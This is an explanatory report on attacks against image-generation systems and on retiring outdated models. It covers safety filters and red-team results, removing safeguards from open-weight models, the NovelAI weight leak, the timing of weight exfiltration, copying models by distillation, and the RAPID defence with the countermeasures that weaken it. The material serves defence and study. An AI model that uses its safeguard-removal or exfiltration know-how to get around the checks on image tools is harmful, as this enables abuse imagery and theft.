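# Security of image-generation systems and the retirement of outdated models

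## What is an image-generation system made of, and which parts can be attacked or go out of date?

An image-generation system is software that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many can also alter a picture that the user uploads. OpenAI released DALL-E in 2021 and the much better DALL-E 2 a year later. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) lists Midjourney, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the competitors that followed. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

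Outsiders attack these systems much as they attack other valuable software, by stealing the model, getting into customers' accounts or taking over the machine. Other people do harm without breaking into anything, for example by making sexual pictures of a real person who never agreed to them (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls harms of this sort well documented but adds that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Old models complicate both problems because they may still be running somewhere long after their makers have replaced them.

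The central part of an image-generation system is a model, which consists of weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model. A checkpoint is a file that holds all of a model's weights at one moment. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's machines and people use the model through a website or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which programs send each other requests). With an open-weight model, the developer lets anyone download the weights and run them. Most of what follows about security and retirement depends on whether a model is hosted or open-weight.

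### One request through a hosted service

When a firm's software sends a prompt to a hosted image-generation service, the request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. The provider bills the firm for every request made with that key, no matter who wrote the prompt.

The prompt first goes through a safety filter, a separate check that blocks prompts or finished pictures that break the rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the order of that model's checks. A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it violates them. Requests that pass go to the image system, where a monitor (another trained model) checks the text and any uploaded picture, both separately and together, since a harmless photograph and a short instruction can combine to make a malicious edit.

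If nothing blocks the request, generation begins. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) describes Stable Diffusion's workflow in four steps. First, a text encoder turns the words into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. The program then produces a block of random noise. Next, a denoising network passes over this block repeatedly, typically 50 times, each time predicting the noise and removing part of it, while the text vectors steer the result towards a bicycle and a wall. Finally, an image decoder turns the cleaned block into a picture.

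The block of noise is much smaller than the finished picture, which reduces the computation needed to make large pictures, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPID*. Developers first train an encoder E, which compresses a picture x into a code z = E(x), called the latent, and a decoder D, which rebuilds the picture from z. They then add noise to latents and train the denoising network to recover the clean ones. The designer's request comes with no picture to compress, so the system starts from a random z, cleans it step by step and returns D(z).

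This chain may not describe every hosted service. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as built into GPT‑4o, a large model that also handles text, whereas the DALL-E models were separate. The checks before and after generation can be applied to either design.

The monitor checks the finished image and blocks it if it breaks policy. OpenAI then marks where the image came from by attaching metadata in the industry's C2PA format and embedding SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, in the image itself. The watermark is partly a backup, because metadata is stored beside the image in the file and is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot.

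The last part is storage, which gives attackers something else to steal. According to OpenAI's data documentation for developers, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days, including for its image endpoints. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, but OpenAI still scans the pictures they upload for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and keeps any that its classifier flags so that a person can review them. Because an API key identifies only the firm, OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* also asks developers to send a stable identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can trace misuse to one person and is less likely to disrupt the whole organisation's access.

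OpenAI tested the whole stack with prompts written to provoke forbidden pictures. With Sunburst, the larger of the two 2.5 models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. That last figure was 1.64% for its predecessor, Images 2.0, but the difference is not statistically significant. The results varied by subject. Of the political prompts, 90.4% ended harmlessly and the safeguards blocked 9.2%, while only 10.4% of the sexual prompts ended harmlessly and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. The blocked share includes both refused prompts and stopped pictures, so it doesn't show how many of the sexual pictures the model would have drawn without safeguards. Still, nearly all the protection that OpenAI measured in this category came from the checks around the model. OpenAI acknowledges in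 the card that automated labels contain errors and that a fixed set of hostile prompts differs from ordinary traffic, so the 1.09% can't be applied to the 4 billion weekly pictures. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, which has a separate card on its *Deployment safety* site.

### The same request on a home computer

Now the designer downloads an open-weight model, probably from a model hub (a website where people share model files) such as Hugging Face or Civitai, and generates the bicycle image on her own machine. The encoder, the denoising network and the decoder do the same work as before. But there is no provider between her and the model, so she can keep or remove nearly everything that surrounded generation in the hosted service.

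No language model screens her prompt unless she installs one. The download may include an image filter. *InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's AAIG group, mentions the safety checker built into Stable Diffusion, which flags sexual content. That checker is a separate component that runs after the decoder, so the owner of the machine can turn it off, along with any watermark the program adds at the end. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that filters are often ineffective for open models for this reason. No provider keeps a log, and there is no account to suspend.

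Someone who has a copy of the model's weights cannot simply switch off the safeguards the developer built into them, but can counteract these safeguards by training the model further. The developer may, for instance, have kept certain pictures out of the training data or used concept erasure, which means editing the weights so that the model no longer depicts a chosen subject.

Further training is also how people ordinarily adapt open-weight models for innocent purposes. They take a base model, from which other models are derived, and train it on a smaller collection of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and trains on photographs of cows. Until recently this took a lot of computing power, but a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) needs much less. A LoRA is a small add-on file that changes what a base model produces, for example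 by adding a style or a person's likeness, while the original weights stay frozen. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the LoRA supplies two thin tables, B and A, and the program computes with W + BA in place of W. Retraining a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers means adjusting a million values, whereas a LoRA of rank 8 has 1,000 × 8 values in one thin table and 8 × 1,000 in the other, or 16,000 in all. Hawkins and colleagues report that as few as 20 pictures, 24 GB of graphics memory and about 15 minutes are enough to make a LoRA of a particular person. OpenAI, by contrast, does not offer customers a way to train its GPT-Image-2 model further.

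Someone who runs an image generator at home keeps her prompts and pictures out of a company's logs, where they could be stolen. But she is responsible for the security of the machine and every file she puts on it, including custom nodes, which are third-party plug-ins for ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program that users run themselves.

### Why a provider can change a filter in minutes but not the weights

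*GuardPaint* (2026) lists five ways developers can try to prevent forbidden images: filtering the prompt, classifying the output, editing the weights, steering the generation while it runs, and aligning the model's overall output with the rules. Providers can apply some of these much faster than others.

Part of any filter consists of settings, such as a list of blocked terms, a written policy or the score above which a picture is forbidden. The provider can change these on its own servers, and the new rule applies from the next request. OpenAI's image API reference documents a moderation setting that developers can switch between "auto" and the less restrictive "low" on each request, without changing the model. Other changes can be slower because the monitor is itself a trained model, and improving its judgement on a new kind of abuse may take new training data and time.

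Weights have no such settings, because whatever produces a subject, such as nudity or a certain actor's face, is spread over a great many numbers that also help to produce other things. So the developer has to train the model further and then retest everything it did well before. InGuard notes the cost of such updates and the risk that removing one concept disturbs harmless ones with similar meanings.

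Customers may also want the weights left alone, since a firm that has tuned its prompts to a model wants the same results next month. Providers therefore offer snapshots, which are fixed, dated model versions, alongside aliases, which are names that the provider can point at a newer version. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-Image-2 lists the alias `gpt-image-2` and the snapshot `gpt-image-2-2026-04-21`, and describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. Editing the weights behind a dated snapshot would defeat its purpose, so corrected weights would probably arrive as a new snapshot, which customers using the old one would not get until they switched. The name of an alias also does not guarantee that the model is new. For example, OpenAI's `chatgpt-image-latest` is an alias for the image snapshot that ChatGPT previously used.

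A filter can change while the model snapshot behind it stays the same. A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *DALL-E API*, seems to describe such a case. A user reports that the old DALL-E models had begun to reject innocent-looking prompts and suspects that OpenAI had put a newer model's stricter filter in front of them. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but the complaint illustrates how a quick fix can block harmless prompts.

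Filters outside the model have other weaknesses. According to InGuard, a prompt classifier that is small enough to be fast tends to be less accurate, and a picture filter acts only after the system has done all the computation for the picture. InGuard puts the checks inside the generation process, where they grade the encoded prompt, steer risky prompts towards a safe picture and test the half-finished latent. On a benchmark that the same researchers built, it reached safety rates between 97.9% and 98.8% on five open-weight models, at least equal to the conventional filters. Because InGuard doesn't change the base model's weights, the provider of a hosted service can add the checks without retraining, but someone who downloads the model can leave them out, as with Stable Diffusion's checker.

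### What attackers go after

An attacker has reason to target an image-generation system for its weights, paid access and stored pictures. Two other targets are the host machine, which is the computer that runs the model, and the integrity of the model file, which is the assurance that the file is exactly as its developer published it.

| Asset | Attack | Who is hurt | Section that deals with it |
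|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone steals or leaks the file | The developer, who loses control of the model, and people whom others then depict with no filter in the way | How have the weights of image models been stolen or leaked? |
| Weights, by imitation | Someone trains a new model on the pictures that the service returns | The developer, whose investment a rival gets cheaply | Can an image model be copied through the pictures it returns? |
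| Paid access | Someone steals an API key or takes over an account | The customer, who gets the bill and the blame, and anyone depicted in abusive pictures made with that access | How have outsiders got into hosted image services? |
| Users' prompts and pictures | Someone breaks into the storage or finds it open | The users and the people in their pictures | How have outsiders got into hosted image services? |
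| Host machine | Someone exploits a flaw in the image program or plants a hostile plug-in | The machine's owner and anyone whose data it holds | How are self-run image tools and downloaded model files attacked? |
| Integrity of the model file | Someone alters the file or puts a false one in its place | Everyone who downloads and runs it | How are self-run image tools and downloaded model files attacked? |

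The weights appear twice because an attacker can get much of their value without the file. Wang and colleagues point out that the provider keeps the denoising network and the latents private but sends the decoded picture to the user. A rival can collect those pictures for distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs to imitate it. This attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary use because the attacker uses the service just as a customer would.

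The table doesn't include misuse by paying customers or home users, because they aren't attacking anyone's system. The people harmed are usually those shown in the pictures, who may have no dealings with the provider.

### Two ways to become outdated

A model's weights stay the same after release, so a checkpoint from 2022 does the same calculations today as when its developer published it. A model becomes outdated because of changes around it, and this happens in two ways that people often confuse.

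A model can become outdated when the copy in use has no fix for a known flaw. For example, researchers or abusers may find prompts that get past its filter, or someone may discover a security hole in the program that loads the model file. This can happen even if the developer still maintains the model, when the user has not installed the latest version.

A model can also stop being maintained. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI calls models "legacy" when they no longer receive updates, deprecated when it has announced their retirement, and shut down when they no longer accept requests. A legacy model may have no known flaws when its updates stop, but nobody has committed to fixing any that are found later.

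The provider of a hosted model can reduce both problems by putting a current filter in front of an old model, as the forum user suspected OpenAI of doing with DALL-E, and can eventually switch the model off. OpenAI retired DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better filter or a corrected checkpoint, but cannot install either on the computers of people who already have the old one. Hawkins and colleagues found in a study published in 2025 that Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Download counts overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, but even a small fraction of 3 million is a lot of copies that the developer cannot update or withdraw.

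## How have the weights of image models been stolen or leaked?

Two well-known leaks of image models' weights date from 2022. In August, someone reportedly posted Stable Diffusion's weights on a message board days before their public release. In October, the weights of NovelAI's image model leaked after an intruder broke into the code repositories of Anlatan, the US company behind the subscription service. The second leak was more serious for the developer, because Anlatan sold access to its model and kept the weights private. It is also easier to trace, because Anlatan sent copyright notices to the websites where copies appeared.

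### The NovelAI breach

NovelAI began in 2021 as a tool for writing stories with a language model. Anlatan added image generation on 3 October 2022, using a version of Stable Diffusion that it had trained further on anime-style pictures. Three days later an intruder got into the company's repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and the source code of its software leaked. (A repository is a project's folder of files together with the history of changes to them.)

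No one could make NovelAI's pictures with the source code alone. The evidence that the weights leaked too comes from copyright notices, which US law lets owners send to websites to ask them to remove infringing material. GitHub publishes the notices it processes. In one dated 30 November, Anlatan (2022) complained that it had now caught the same user twice "distributing our model and development code". The signer swore to the notice's accuracy under penalty of perjury, which makes it much firmer confirmation than users' forum posts.

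According to the notice, the user's repository contained a copy of "hydra", a part of NovelAI's server software that Anlatan kept in a private repository. The front page of the user's repository also linked to downloads of other leaked software. Such links make takedowns less effective, because removing the page from GitHub doesn't remove files hosted elsewhere.

Anlatan also had to list the repository's forks, which are copies made by other users, because GitHub treats each fork as a separate repository. It listed 23. Sixteen have "NovelAI" in their names, while the original and the other seven have "ImageAI" instead, so the original's owner probably renamed it after most of the copies were made. All the names include "lowvram", which suggests a version for graphics cards with little memory. Before disabling anything, GitHub contacted some or all of the repositories' owners to give them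 a chance to make changes.

Besides GitHub, "leaked checkpoint" files of NovelAI's model were given out through notebooks on Colab, a Google service for running code in a browser, according to two complaints that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November 2022. Colab runs the code on Google's hardware, so people without a suitable graphics card could use the model through a notebook. In one complaint, Anlatan adds that Google's form would not accept a Colab address, so it gave a Google Drive address instead. Someone has pasted the text of both complaints into a Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* (roughly, "anything-v3.0, suspected copyright infringement"), with links to Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests.

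NovelAI also sent a notice to Hugging Face, which filed it under 22 November 2022. Eight weeks after the breach, on the date of the GitHub notice, Anlatan was still finding copies.

Anlatan eventually published the weights itself. NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* lists the company's first anime models as retired and links to their weights, which the company offers under both the original Stable Diffusion licence and a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. The file history on NovelAI's Hugging Face page dates the first upload of the main model to 20 August 2024, about 22 months after the breach.

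The official release also shows what the thief gained. According to NovelAI's model card, the download contains only the denoising network and the part that converts between pictures and latents. Users can copy the rest from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the public model that Anlatan started from. The secret part of the stolen model was therefore what Anlatan's training had changed. NovelAI also tells users to take the text vectors from the second-to-last layer of the text encoder, because Anlatan trained the model that way. Someone who had the weights but not this detail would probably have got worse pictures, which is one reason leaked code makes leaked weights more useful.

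Anlatan's newer models have made the stolen one less commercially valuable. The company now sells a fifth version, which it says is twice the size of version 4.5 and took 268,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips to train. But the stolen model leaked three days after its launch, when it was the one customers were paying for.

### Did the stolen weights end up in other models?

People who run image models at home often make new ones by merging, which means averaging the weights of two models of the same design number by number. A merge of models A and B with 30% of B is 0.7A + 0.3B. The calculation is quick and needs no training pictures. People also merge merged models. Mixing the model above equally with a third that contains none of B reduces B's share to 15%.

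Users have accused the makers of popular anime models of using the leaked NovelAI file in this way, including in the Hugging Face discussion mentioned above. The accuser there cites Anlatan's two complaints to Google as proof, but they concern the notebooks and don't mention the accused model. The heading also mentions a $500,000 fine, which appears nowhere in the pasted text. Other users dismissed the accusation as spam and denied that the accuser had any connection with Anlatan.

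An account named githubLEAKnovelai made a more specific accusation against another family of merged models. It claimed that their recipe, the list of models and proportions in the mix, includes the leaked file. A recipe published by the maker would be strong evidence, but this claim comes from an anonymous account whose name suggests it was created for the dispute. Anlatan has confirmed that people distributed its model, but neither accusation comes with confirmation from Anlatan that a particular merged model contains it.

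Anyone can now test such a claim, assuming that the weights Anlatan published match the stolen ones. Let W be Stable Diffusion 1.4, N the NovelAI model and S the model under suspicion. The three resemble one another anyway if S also descends from W, so the test has to look at what changed after W. The difference N − W is what Anlatan's training added, and S − W is everything that the makers of S added. The tester then calculates

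α = ⟨S − W, N − W⟩ / ⟨N − W, N − W⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. If S is a plain merge of W and N, then S − W = α(N − W), and the formula returns N's exact share.

The result is less exact if S also has other models mixed in. If their changes are unrelated to Anlatan's, they add almost nothing to the sum, and α still comes out close to N's share. But a model trained separately on similar anime pictures may have changed in similar ways, which would raise α without any theft. A result near zero would therefore be stronger evidence that a model doesn't contain N than a moderate result would be that it does. The user who started the first discussion offered no comparison of this kind.

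One reply there asks whether NovelAI had itself committed piracy by training on artists' work. Anlatan had trained on pictures from Danbooru, a site where users repost anime art, often without the artist's permission, and Danbooru publicly distanced itself from the company. This may help explain why some users had little sympathy for Anlatan's notices, but it doesn't affect whether a merged model contains the stolen weights.

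### Stable Diffusion before its release

The evidence for the August leak is thinner. *Incident 314*, an entry in the AI Incident Database based on a single TechCrunch article, states that Stable Diffusion "was reportedly leaked on 4chan prior to its release date" and that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The entry dates the incident to 17 August 2022, about five days before the public release, which the software developer Simon Willison (2022) noted in *22nd August 2022*, his log of links for that day.

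The developer was about to give the model away, so the leak made it available only five days early. The leaked copy would have lacked any safeguard due to arrive with the official download. But Stability AI promised in its release announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, to provide tools to "reduce potential adverse outcomes" in the following weeks, so at least some of the protection was going to come after the release anyway. The people making celebrity deepfakes could also have downloaded the same model legally on 22 August. The leak probably did more to hasten the abuse than to increase it.

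A leak matters more when the developer has not yet decided whether to publish the model. Testing may still reveal a reason to withhold it or train it further, and a leak removes that choice because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

### The intrusion at Suno

The music generator Suno had a similar break-in, which became public in 2026. The hacker reportedly got in with an employee's stolen credentials. According to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, the hacker accessed information on hundreds of thousands of customers and payment information from the payment processor Stripe. The hacker also gave the outlet data about Suno's training libraries, and the stolen source code showed how the company had collected millions of songs and lyrics from other services.

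Suno makes music, but an image company has the same kinds of things to lose. Its code shows where the training pictures came from, which can embarrass the company or help people who want to sue it. A customer's stolen API key lets a thief use the model at the customer's expense. Stolen employee credentials are more dangerous because they give access to whatever the employee can open, which may include the weights.

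### How long a theft takes

Once an intruder can read the weights file, the remaining obstacle is copying it out. On a line that carries 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second, a 4 GB checkpoint, about the size of an early Stable Diffusion file, takes about 5 minutes to copy. A 1 TB model, a plausible size for a very large language model, takes about 22 hours.

| File | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s | Speed limit that would stretch the copying to 30 days |
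|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 2 min 40 s | 16 s | 1.6 s | 6.2 kbit/s |
| 4 GB | 5 min 20 s | 32 s | 3.2 s | 12.3 kbit/s |
| 1 TB | 22 h 13 min | 2 h 13 min | 13 min 20 s | 3.1 Mbit/s |

The 2 GB row matters because a thief can often shrink the file before taking it. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the size and usually does little harm to the pictures. A thief can also leave out any part that is already public, just as NovelAI left the text encoder out of its own release.

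The last column shows how low an egress limit, meaning a cap on outgoing traffic, would have to be to make theft slow. The limit must also be high enough for the service to do its work. If a finished picture takes up 1.5 MB, a machine limited to 12.3 kbit/s could send one every 16 minutes, which is too slow for a commercial service. At 3.1 Mbit/s, the limit for the 1 TB model, it could send one about every 4 seconds.

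Image models are unusually hard to protect by limiting outgoing data, because their weights are small and their outputs are large. A 4 GB checkpoint is as large as about 2,700 pictures of 1.5 MB each. A language model's answer may take up only 4 kB, so a 1 TB model is as large as 250 million answers, and a provider can set a tight limit without customers noticing. Image generation built into a large language model, as OpenAI describes for GPT‑4o, may be easier to protect because the model's file is larger, but the provider still has to send out the pictures.

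A provider can make a tight limit on outgoing data more workable by running the denoising network and the decoder on separate machines, so that the first machine only has to send out latents. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the latent for a 512 × 512 pixel image has 64 × 64 × 4 numbers, or about 33 kB at 16 bits each. Under the same limit of 12.3 kbit/s, the machine could send one every 21 seconds, which is slow but no longer unreasonable.

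This helps a small service more than a large one. An intruder who controls 100 machines can take a different piece of the file from each, which cuts the 30 days to about 7 hours. A cap on the company's total traffic doesn't solve the problem either, because it has to leave room for the pictures the service sends. OpenAI reports 4 billion pictures a week, or about 6,600 a second. At 1.5 MB each, that is roughly 10 GB every second, more than twice the size of a 4 GB checkpoint.

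For a file this small, it makes more sense to restrict where a machine can send data than how fast. The machine that holds the weights can be allowed to contact only the next machine in the chain, so it has no route to an outside address. An alarm can supplement this rule, but it needs to cut the connection automatically. If the alarm goes off once a machine has sent 100 MB somewhere unusual, a thief using the 100 Mbit/s line triggers it after 8 seconds and has the whole file about 5 minutes later, before most security teams could react.

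### Protecting the stored file

The cheapest defence is to give fewer people and machines access to the weights. Most employees need to use the model but not copy it, so the company can let them send prompts while allowing only a few accounts to read the weights. It can also keep the weights out of code repositories, where access tends to be broader. Deleting a checkpoint that someone added to a repository by mistake isn't enough, because a full copy of the repository normally includes its history, with the deleted file still in it.

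Companies can make stolen passwords less useful by requiring employees to sign in with a physical security key and by issuing credentials that expire within hours. These measures would make an intrusion like the one reported at Suno harder, but an intruder who controls an employee's computer can still act through it while the employee is signed in.

Encrypted storage protects the weights if someone steals a disk or finds a storage folder open to the internet. It does little against an intruder who has logged in as someone with permission to decrypt the file, because the system decrypts it for them. The company should therefore keep the decryption key in a separate system and release it only to the machines that run the model. In its GitHub notice, Anlatan answered "No" to a question about whether it claimed to have technological measures controlling access to its work. That doesn't prove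 that it stored the model unencrypted, because the question concerns a separate legal claim about breaking digital locks.

Even well-encrypted weights are normally readable in the machine's memory while the model runs. Secure hardware prevents much of this exposure. The processor keeps the memory encrypted and produces a signed statement of which software the machine has loaded. A key server sends the decryption key only if the statement matches its list of approved software. An administrator who logs in to the machine then can't simply copy the weights from memory, but a flaw in the approved software could still let an attacker read them.

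Secure hardware does not help when a developer gives the weights to outside testers before a release, because the testers need to run them on their own machines. The developer can still make each copy traceable by adding a different pattern of tiny changes to its weights. If a copy leaks, the developer can compare it with the patterns to identify whose it was. Merging or further training weakens the pattern, and tracing cannot undo the leak, but testers who know their copies are marked have a reason to protect them.

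## Can an image model be copied through the pictures it returns?

A copier can distil a hosted model through ordinary requests, a method that Wang and colleagues call query-based distillation. The copier sends the service a set of prompts, saves the picture returned for each, and trains a substitute model to produce similar pictures from the same prompts. The substitute is usually an open-weight model that can already draw, so the training only has to make its pictures more like the service's.

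The substitute can pick up the service's visual style, how it handles particular subjects and some of its skill at following prompts. It can't pick up much that the copier never asked for, because the pairs contain no examples of it. The copier doesn't obtain the service's weights, and the substitute may differ from the original model in size and design. Comparing weights, which can expose a merged NovelAI model, therefore doesn't work here, and a provider who suspects copying has to look for evidence in the pictures.

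### What 100,000 pictures cost

OpenAI bills for pictures by the token, a small unit of data, and its *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* page lists a price of $30 per million output tokens. The price of a picture depends on its size and quality. *GPT Image 2 Pricing*, a page from the reseller Segmind, gives measured prices from April 2026 for a 1024 × 768 pixel picture made with the previous model: about 1 cent at low quality, 4 cents at medium and 15 cents at high. According to a user's post in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, token prices did not change with version 2.5, so these figures should still be roughly right.

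At 4 cents each, 100,000 pictures cost $4,000. They would cost $1,000 at low quality and $15,000 at high quality. The prompts add only $50, at 100 tokens each and $5 per million text tokens.

In practice a copier pays more than this, because some pictures turn out badly. *Pico-Banana-400K* (Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $100,000 for a dataset of 386,000 edited pictures and editing sessions, or 26 cents per example. The team, at Apple, edited real photographs with Google's Nano-Banana model, scored each result with a second Google model, and retried edits that scored below about 0.7 out of 1. Some examples also contain up to five edits in a row. At 26 cents each, 100,000 usable examples would cost $26,000, still far less than collecting billions of pictures and training a model from scratch.

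### Copying in practice

Several research groups have published datasets of pictures made by closed models. For *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected 91,000 pictures from GPT-4o, which generated 45,000 from written prompts and 46,000 by editing existing pictures. They then trained Janus-Pro, an open-weight model, on the whole set in 6 hours, using one machine with eight graphics processors.

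The new model, Janus-4o, follows prompts better than Janus-Pro. It scored 0.80 overall on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, places and colours, up from Janus-Pro's 0.76. The largest gain, from 0.58 to 0.70, was in giving each object its own colour. Janus-4o can also edit pictures, which Janus-Pro could not. It scored 3.26 on an editing benchmark, just above the 3.17 of an open model trained on a million examples. The human evidence is weaker. One person compared the two models on 52 prompts and preferred Janus-4o 27 times and Janus-Pro 11 times, with 14 ties.

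Chen and colleagues' tables show that Janus improved, but they leave out GPT-4o, the model it learned from, so they don't show how close it came. Janus-4o is probably far from a full replacement, but that may not matter much to a rival who lacks one particular skill, such as editing.

Copiers can also target particular skills. *OpenGPT-4o-Image* (2025) sorts its generation examples by skill, with 13,000 for controlling style, 10,000 for scientific pictures and 3,000 for writing text inside a picture. *Echo-4o* (2025) mentions a much larger collection, JourneyDB, which holds 4 million pictures from various text-to-image models.

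These teams all announced what they were doing, but a company copying a rival's product would keep quiet. The better evidence of covert copying concerns language models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic about large campaigns that used many accounts to copy skills such as reasoning and coding. The published datasets show that the same method works on image models, but they don't show how often competitors use it.

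### Building the protection into the decoder

Researchers had already found ways to make pictures harmful to train on. Glaze, Nightshade and PhotoGuard, designed mainly to protect artists' work and personal photographs, make changes to a picture that people barely notice but that mislead a model. Each tool has to compute its changes separately for every picture. Wang and colleagues timed this on a professional graphics card, using 1024 × 1024 pixel pictures. PhotoGuard took 118.94 seconds per picture, Glaze 120.15 and Nightshade 120.27. A single-step method took 4.53 seconds but still needed about 33 GB of memory.

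These methods are too slow for a large service. At OpenAI's rate of about 6,600 pictures a second, PhotoGuard would need about 790,000 cards running continuously and the single-step method about 30,000, assuming each card protects one picture at a time.

Wang and colleagues' own defence, RAPID, replaces the image decoder with one the provider trains once, in advance. It adds no time because the service has to run a decoder anyway. A copier's training program normally starts by compressing each collected picture into a latent with the substitute model's encoder. RAPID exploits this step by producing pictures that look almost normal to people but that the encoder turns into the wrong latents, and the substitute learns from those.

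To train the new decoder, the provider sends the same latent through both the old and the new decoder, which gives a normal picture and a protected one. Both pictures then go through the encoder of a stand-in for the copier's model. Training adjusts the new decoder to make this total as small as possible:

L = λ_v·L_vis − λ_z·L_latent − λ_c·L_color

L_vis measures the visible differences between the two pictures. L_latent is the distance between their latents in the stand-in model. L_color measures how far the protected picture's colours are from the normal picture's after the stand-in has compressed and rebuilt the protected one. Because of the minus signs, training increases L_latent and L_color while keeping L_vis small. Wang and colleagues set λ_v to 1,000 and the other two weights below 1, which gives L_vis priority.

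RAPID includes a colour term because a large distance between latents did not always spoil the rebuilt picture. Training for latent distance alone produced a larger distance than RAPID did (115 compared with 104), but it shifted the colours of the rebuilt pictures by only 2.8 units, compared with 7.2 for RAPID.

The older methods worked poorly when Wang and colleagues built them into a decoder. PhotoGuard, for example, pushes each picture's latent towards that of a black image. This is possible when every picture gets its own changes, but a decoder has one set of weights for all pictures. Let Δθ be a small change to those weights and AΔθ the resulting shift in all the latents. The older methods that aim at a target minimise ‖AΔθ − d‖², where d holds the shift each picture needs to reach its target. Usually no single Δθ can produce all those shifts. RAPID instead makes ‖AΔθ‖² large, and the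 shift can be in any direction.

The team tested RAPID with four open-weight models standing in for the hosted service (SSD, PixArt, SDXL and Shuttle3) and four sets of subjects. In each case, a simulated copier trained SSD on the service's pictures. The table shows the substitute's score on QAlign, an automatic rating of picture quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), first after training on normal pictures and then after training on protected ones.

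| Model that the copier imitates | Animal faces | Pokémon-style pictures | Human faces | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3.02 → 1.84 | 2.95 → 1.93 | 3.97 → 1.95 | 4.17 → 1.76 |
| PixArt | 3.10 → 1.59 | 3.68 → 1.45 | 4.18 → 1.91 | 4.32 → 1.74 |
| SDXL | 3.61 → 1.64 | 4.22 → 2.78 | 4.26 → 2.03 | 4.21 → 2.59 |
| Shuttle3 | 3.56 → 1.50 | 4.33 → 1.77 | 4.57 → 1.81 | 4.61 → 2.18 |
| None (SSD before any copying) | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.91 | 4.51 |

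Protected pictures produced a worse substitute in all 16 cases. The last row makes this less impressive, because SSD scored higher before any copying than 15 of the 16 substitutes trained on normal pictures. In those 15 cases, copying made the model's pictures worse by this measure even with no defence. QAlign also doesn't measure how closely the substitute resembles the service, and that resemblance is what a copier wants. The results show that RAPID damages training, but not that it stops a copier who would otherwise succeed.

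The small scale of the test is probably part of the reason. Wang and colleagues assume a copier can make unlimited requests, but the one they simulated trained on only 500 pictures per subject, which would cost $20 at 4 cents each.

The protected pictures that customers receive differ slightly from the normal ones, by 1.6 to 1.9 units on a standard scale of colour difference, where 1 unit is roughly the smallest difference people can see. RAPID also can't distinguish a rival from an honest customer who trains a small model on pictures she has bought, so it would probably spoil her model as well.

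### Would cleaning the pictures undo it?

A copier who suspects a defence can process the pictures before training on them. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on pictures of animal faces, with PixArt as the service. In this test, a substitute trained on normal pictures scored 3.10, and one trained on protected pictures that had not been processed scored 1.59. The last column below shows how much of that gap each countermeasure closed.

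| What the copier does | Substitute's QAlign score | Share of the lost quality recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Crops the pictures slightly | 1.87 | 19% |
| Trains in a way meant to resist hidden changes | 2.31 | 48% |
| Compresses and rebuilds the pictures with a public model | 2.39 | 53% |
| Saves them as compressed JPEG files | 2.59 | 66% |
| Adds random noise | 2.74 | 76% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that RAPID withstands these countermeasures because none brings the score back to 3.10. But adding noise, which takes no skill, undoes much of the protection. It recovers three quarters of the lost score and brings the substitute close to the undefended result on two other automatic ratings, of aesthetics (5.92 against 5.97) and of how much people are likely to like the pictures (20.78 against 20.80). The substitute still does much worse on FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which measures how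 far a set of pictures is from a reference set. Its FID is 108 with noise, compared with 60 without any defence (lower is better).

Copiers have trouble picking out the protected pictures. A detector that looked for unusual pictures did no better than chance. Mixing the protected pictures with unprotected ones doesn't fully work either, since the substitute model still scored only 2.54 when a fifth of its training pictures were protected.

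Wang and colleagues tested each countermeasure only on its own. They didn't test a cleaning program based on a diffusion model, which could add noise to the pictures and then remove it, or a copier with 100,000 pictures. More training made the substitute worse in their experiments, which suggests that the defence might hold at a larger scale, but that training repeated the same few pictures rather than adding new ones.

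The protection also depends on the design of the copier's model. Protection trained against one encoder transfers poorly to models with a very different one. Training against several encoders at once helped, but the evidence is a set of example pictures from two substitutes. RAPID also has no latents to disturb in a substitute that works directly on pixels. Wang and colleagues didn't test a model like Janus-Pro, which turns pictures into a sequence of tokens. Chen and colleagues trained a model of this kind on GPT-4o's pictures.

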